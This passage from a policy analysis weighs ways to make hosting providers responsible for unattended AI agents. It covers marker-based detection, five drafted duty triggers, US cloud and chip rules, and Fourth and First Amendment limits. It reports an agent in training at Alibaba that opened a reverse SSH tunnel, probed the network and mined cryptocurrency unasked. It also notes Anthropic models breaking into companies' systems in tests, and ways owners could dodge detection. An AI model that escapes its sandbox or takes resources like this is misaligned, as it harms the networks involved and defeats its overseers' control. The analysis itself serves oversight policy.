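Exact codes work very well if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they placed in a conversation or in a server's response during a hacking exercise. Codes placed in web pages were less reliable, because an agent's software may summarise a page and drop the code before the model sees it.

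They instead plant a combination of ordinary features, such as a certain topic, tone and writing style, which can survive a summary. A classifier then looks for sessions with enough of them. The table shows the results for five planted features. The last column was added to show what each error rate would mean in practice.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | False matches per 10,000 sessions |
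|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

This is the problem of rare targets again, because a large model provider may well have more than 10,000 sessions active in the period, and only one belongs to the agent in question. Stricter settings help. With nine planted features and six needed for a match, the method found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others, or 20 in 10,000. An abuse team could review that many matches, but they are still far too many accounts to suspend automatically.

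Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, pages from a public web archive and an agent they built, not on a commercial model provider's logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. Owners can weaken the method by rewriting what their agents read, though this usually makes the agents perform worse.

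The method works only if the agent's model provider keeps logs and cooperates, and if somebody can predict what the agent will read. It doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model themselves. A match proves only that the marker reached a model. If someone sent the reference code in a letter to the company with the document-sorting job (4), that job would match too, and the model provider would have to look for tool calls in the session to tell it apart from an agent.

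A hosting provider could use the method to follow up a complaint, but not to search its data centres for agents. The method identifies an account at the model provider, which the hosting provider would then have to match to one of its own customers. To do that, the two companies would need a lawful way to compare their customer records. If the matched customer had declared no agents, the match would be good evidence of a breach.

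## Five ways to write the provider's duty

Even if most customers declare their agents, a law or contract still has to state which workloads a hosting provider's duty covers. Suppose the duty is modest, and the provider must record who is responsible for each covered workload and be able to stop it within an hour. The five drafts below, none taken from a real bill, illustrate ways to choose those workloads.

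- A (status): The duty covers every unattended AI agent. In such a workload, a language model chooses the actions, tools carry them out, the results return to the model, and no person approves individual actions.
- B (product): The duty covers every customer of a service that the provider sells for running AI agents.
- C (threshold): The duty covers any workload that makes more than 100 calls to a language model in a day and also performs more than 100 commands or outbound actions, if nobody from the customer has signed in during the past hour.
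- D (declaration): Customers must declare their unattended agents. The duty covers those, and any undeclared agent once somebody gives the provider credible evidence of it.
- E (conduct): The provider must stop and record any workload that attacks other computers, mines cryptocurrency or copies itself to other machines, whether or not a language model drives it.

### The triggers on the eight workloads

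The table shows which workloads each draft would cover in normal operation.

| Workload | A. Status | B. Product | C. Threshold | D. Declaration | E. Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly backup | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. CI pipeline | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Scaling by forecast | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| 4. Document sorting | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Support chatbot | If it has tools | If on an agent service | Usually yes | If it has tools and the customer declares it | No |
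| 6. Coding agent in CI | Yes | If on an agent service | Usually no | If the customer declares it | No |
| 7. Personal agent | Yes | If on an agent service | Yes | If the customer declares it | No |
| 8. Supervised coding agent | No | If on an agent service | Disputed | No | No |

**Status (A)** produces roughly the results a legislator would want, because it simply states the aim. It defines "unattended" as the absence of approvals, which is only one possible meaning. But providers can't apply it, because they can rarely see approvals from outside.

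**Product (B)** covers the personal agent if its owner rents a managed agent server, but not if the owner installs the same program on an ordinary server. A drafter also has to define the product narrowly, because if an agent service were any service on which a customer can run an agent, every rented server would qualify. The January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers had a similarly broad definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, it included any service that provides basic computing resources on which a customer can run "software that is not predefined". A workable definition would depend on what the provider advertises or installs in advance.

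**Threshold (C)** does badly on the test workloads. It covers the document-sorting job, which isn't an agent, because the job makes 100,000 calls in a night and writes 100,000 labels to a database. It also covers the personal agent. If that agent wakes 48 times a day and makes five calls each time, it makes 240 calls a day. All but the last call of each session lead to an action, so it takes 192 actions.

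The coding agent in CI usually stays below the threshold. At the average pace Zhu and colleagues measured, it would make about 20 tool calls in eight minutes, so it would need five or six runs in a day to pass the threshold. The provider would also have to add up runs on machines it had already deleted. Lowering the threshold to ten would catch the agent, but also any small program that translates a dozen product descriptions and stores the results.

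**Declaration (D)** gives the same answers as A if customers are honest and know what they are running. It is harder to specify how much a provider must know before it has to act on an undeclared agent. One model is the 2024 proposal, which would have required reports from providers with "knowledge" of certain training runs. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness that such a run was highly probable. Regulators could infer that awareness from wilful blindness.

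This standard would stop a provider from ignoring many complaints. But a provider that experimented with a detector would learn of many probable agents and take on duties regarding them, while a competitor that never looked would have none. A drafter could avoid penalizing the more careful company by stating that a detector's alarm alone doesn't count as knowledge.

**Conduct (E)** covers none of the eight while they work as intended, except perhaps the forecasting system. That system rents new machines and starts the customer's software on them, and a carelessly drafted rule might count this as copying itself. The other two verbs, attacking and mining, also need exceptions, because security companies attack their clients' systems with permission and some customers openly rent servers to mine cryptocurrency.

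### Two American rules with something to measure

Trigger C attaches a duty to something a company can measure, as American regulators have tried to do twice for cloud computing. The earlier attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would have required American cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers were and report any who trained large AI models. The obligations would have extended to foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

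Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, list what a report would have contained: the expected computing power of the training run, its start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. A provider can see when a customer uses a lot of computing power, but Allison and Triolo expected it to rely on what the customer reported for much of the rest. The proposal therefore depended partly on customers' declarations, even for some of the largest and most visible workloads in any cloud.

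The proposal also left it to the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical parameters of a "large AI model" later, which makes sense for a threshold that will soon be out of date. Even for a large model, a report was due only if the model could help with malicious hacking, and Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, objects that the proposal didn't explain how anyone would determine that.

The Commerce Department hoped to issue final rules by the end of 2024, but it does not seem to have issued any. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on training runs, and Lu still called the rule a draft in autumn 2025. The other half of the proposal, the identity checks, might return because it goes back to an order from Trump's first term.

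The second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip exports by using the chips remotely in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

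Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

This rule's threshold is based on the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below it by spreading chips over several sites. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Trigger C would need similar provisions, because a customer could divide the personal agent's 240 daily calls among three servers, and an ordinary pipeline can start an agent halfway through a run.

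However, adding up can put a company over the threshold even if it runs no agents. This would happen to a company with 50 small programs that each call a model three times a day and store the answers elsewhere.

The chip rule is also easier to apply than C because it depends on facts about hardware and customers. It requires "robust due diligence", which includes finding out who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That may take a lot of work, but it doesn't require anyone to examine what the customer's programs do.

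### Why a computing threshold misses agents

Extending a hardware threshold to agents would miss nearly all of them, even though providers know what hardware each customer rents. An agent that calls an outside model needs only a fraction of one processor core, so a customer could run thousands of such agents without renting any AI chips.

Even on the model provider's machines, one agent uses very little computing power. The personal agent makes 87,600 calls a year. Suppose that each call gives 50,000 tokens to a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total for the year is:

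87,600 × 50,000 × 2 × 100,000,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the Act counted everyday use in the same way, the personal agent would need more than 11,000 years to reach that number.

The Act doesn't count everyday use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the Act's threshold with Britain's emerging benchmarks and with the threshold in the revoked American order, which was ten times higher. All three apply only to training, not to use of the finished model. Ansari considers this a growing gap, because a model can gain abilities after training if it has more time to reason or works in a loop with tools. A threshold based on training could therefore exempt a modest model that a developer had turned into a capable agent.

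Trigger C measures activity, so it can cover an agent even on the cheapest server. But activity is easier to hide than hardware. A customer can send model calls through a private relay, whereas it would be hard to conceal 760 AI chips from the company that owns them.

### The firewall at Alibaba

Trigger E doesn't require anyone to recognise an agent, and one incident shows how useful that can be. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a language model designed to work as an agent, on tasks in sandboxes where it could call tools and run code. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

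The team initially treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured server or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that caused it.

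In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a connection starts inside a network and lets someone outside send commands back through it, bypassing a firewall's block on incoming traffic. The agent had also used some of the GPUs intended for its training to mine cryptocurrency. The tasks neither asked for nor required these actions.

The firewall worked without any definition of an agent. Under a duty like E, Alibaba Cloud could have stopped the servers at the first alert. Under A, it would have had to establish beforehand that an agent was involved, which even the people training the agent didn't initially suspect. They found the cause by using the agent's own logs, which an outside hosting provider normally wouldn't have.

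*AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, a CircleID article by technology founder Justin Philip Flores, compares this case with Anthropic's. Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests, the first in April 2026, but Anthropic learned of this only in late July, when it reviewed its existing logs. Flores attributes the difference to ordinary network monitoring. Two cases are too few to establish how often such monitoring works, and Flores has a declared interest as the author of a proposed technical standard for monitoring AI traffic. Flores also concedes that firewalls catch conspicuous acts like mining but miss quieter harms, such as a chatbot turning a child against its parents.

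### Whether to drop the distinction altogether

If a firewall can catch a misbehaving agent without identifying it as an agent, perhaps a law doesn't need to mention agents either. The theft of customer records harms a company just as much whether an agent or an ordinary script carries it out. Providers already have tools for detecting attacks and cryptocurrency mining, so E would require little new technology. Customers would also gain nothing by disguising an agent as ordinary software, because the disguise wouldn't hide the attack.

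The break-in at Hugging Face in July supports this view. The machine at Modal only executed commands that arrived from outside, so of the five triggers, only E would clearly have applied to it.

But E applies only once the harm has begun. An agent may have copied a company's passwords before anyone reads the first alert. Some of the harm people fear from unattended agents isn't on E's list either. A personal agent that deletes its owner's photographs, or a chatbot that refunds everyone who complains, is using permissions it really has. A legislator could add "destroys data" to the list, but a provider can't tell a mistaken deletion from an intended one.

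Knowing that an agent is responsible also helps because the right response may be different. Stopping a server ends the damage from a faulty cron job, but an agent whose loop runs elsewhere may carry on from another machine until somebody stops the loop or warns the model provider. At Alibaba, the violations recurred while the team looked for an ordinary cause.

E might change fairly little in practice. Amazon's and Google's terms of use already prohibit illegal activity, as Lu notes, so the law would mainly oblige providers to do what their contracts already allow. That could make them quicker to suspend customers, sometimes by mistake, as when Raisup lost its servers because an ordinary batch job looked like mining. E is still worth having as a minimum because it covers attacks that the other triggers miss, but it is a poor substitute for knowing in advance who is responsible for an agent.

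### How far a provider may look

The status and threshold triggers require a provider to find out much more about its customers than E does. Sometimes the hardware makes this impossible. Confidential computing keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory while the processor uses it, so the host can't read it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it, according to Lu.

If an agent ran on such a machine, the provider couldn't see its instructions, tool descriptions or command history. The provider could still see connections to a model endpoint and measure the traffic, but it couldn't check whether the model's replies led to actions. A legislator couldn't solve this by ordering providers to look, because they would have to weaken or withdraw a service that customers use to protect sensitive data.

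Providers have also made promises about access to customers' data. Lu reports that Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, except where the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and says that it builds no back doors into its products. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. A statute could override Amazon's promise because of the exception for legal requirements, but a voluntary industry code could not. A duty under such a code would therefore have to rely on what providers can already see or on customers' consent.

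**Searching on the government's behalf.** In the United States, a duty to search may also be unconstitutional. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, but courts can treat a company as part of the government if it searches on the government's behalf. Lu uses cases about images of child sexual abuse to examine how this might apply to cloud providers. Federal law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them.

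In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google hadn't acted for the government when it compared customers' files with known images, because no law compelled it to. In *United States v. Bebris*, Facebook only had to state that it had its own business purpose for monitoring its platform. Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would probably have been safe on this point, since it required providers to report what they knew but didn't make them search.

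The same reasoning favours D, under which a provider acts on declarations and complaints. A is the most exposed, because it would make providers search customers' workloads for something they have little business reason to find. E is in between. Providers already look for mining and attacks to protect their own machines, but some appeals courts treat legal compulsion alone as enough to make a search a government search. E would therefore be safer if it required providers to act on what their own monitoring finds, rather than requiring them to monitor.

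Legal protection also depends on the kind of data. Courts have generally not protected records that a company keeps for its own business, such as the telephone numbers a customer dials. Lu expects them to treat billing records and usage logs the same way, but to protect encrypted content. C needs both usage records, such as the number of connections to a model endpoint, and data that is probably content, such as the commands inside a server. Asking customers to consent in the terms of service may not help, because courts disagree about whether accepting such terms gives up the protection.

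Relying on automatic detectors could also limit what the government may examine without a warrant. The government may repeat a search that a private company has already made, but it needs a warrant or some other justification to go further. Two appeals courts have held that investigators went too far when they opened material that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, and two others have ruled the opposite way. In the earlier illustration, where a detector flagged 19,400 workloads, a cautious provider might need a person to examine each one before a regulator saw its contents.

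**Compelled reports.** The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts usually let it require disclosure of plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. A customer's name or the amount of computing power used would probably qualify, but Lu thinks a provider could challenge a duty to judge whether a model might be dangerous. Deciding whether a workload is "unattended" also involves judgement, so the same objection might apply to A. Lu argues that an order to write decryption tools would also be compelled speech.

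These are predictions about how courts might rule. Courts haven't settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption doesn't create such an expectation.

### Providers as regulatory intermediaries

Despite these limits, there is a serious argument for giving cloud companies such duties. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that they act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers by securing the infrastructure, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules.

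Ansari believes this argument also applies to everyday use, because the companies that provide chips for training also answer users' requests to models. But nobody has worked out how it would work in practice. Training customers are large and easy to identify, and their jobs run for a long time, whereas everyday use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Monitoring each request would also reveal more about people's private lives than monitoring a training run.

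Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling everyday use, and found that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. This result assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium skill. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Models that anyone can download are another weakness, since their users can avoid the large providers.

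Hosting providers can feasibly keep records under B and D, which mostly require a name, a contact and a description. They can also take enforcement action once they have evidence of an attack. A and C are less realistic because both depend on verification, which is hard when a hosting provider usually can't read an agent's requests to its model.

The size of the company matters too. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the market for rented computing infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo. Regulators could concentrate on these three if they cared only about huge training runs, but an agent can run almost anywhere. The trade body i2Coalition, in its response to the 2024 proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), describes most of its members as small or medium-sized businesses. A hosting company with ten employees can answer complaints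 about its customers, but it probably can't build and maintain a detector for agents.

### Scoring the triggers

| Trigger | Agents missed | Ordinary jobs caught | What the provider must look at | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Status | Few on paper, many in practice | None on paper, many if a detector decides | The inside of the server, and whether people approve actions | Moderate |
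| B. Product | All agents on ordinary servers | Few, such as idle agent software | Its own sales records | Very easy |
| C. Threshold | Short runs and hidden calls | Sorting jobs and some chatbots | Traffic, sign-ins and commands | Easy |
| D. Declaration | Undeclared agents, until someone complains | Almost none | Declarations and complaints | Easy, but it breaks the rules |
| E. Conduct | All, until they do something on the list | Few, such as batch jobs that resemble mining | Traffic and processor use | Fairly hard |

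A customer can get around A by having an employee approve every action without reading it, and around B just by moving to an ordinary server. Under C, a scheduled sign-in would make any agent look attended. E is harder to avoid because the customer has to change what the program does. An attacker can scan a network slowly or mine with half the processor, but then the attack takes longer or the mining earns less.

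C does worst overall of the five, though it looks the most objective. It covers the document-sorting job, usually misses the coding agent in CI, and still requires the provider to know what runs inside the server. Choosing better numbers wouldn't help much, because the sorting job makes far more calls than either agent.

D and E would work best together. D would still require a definition of an unattended agent, but the customer, not the provider, would apply it. E would cover attacks by undeclared agents and by programs that aren't agents. The provider would need a register, a way to receive complaints, and the security monitoring that many providers already have.

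This combination would still miss an undeclared agent that does damage quietly with valid permissions. If such an agent gradually corrupted its owner's customer database, the provider would probably hear about it only after the owner noticed.
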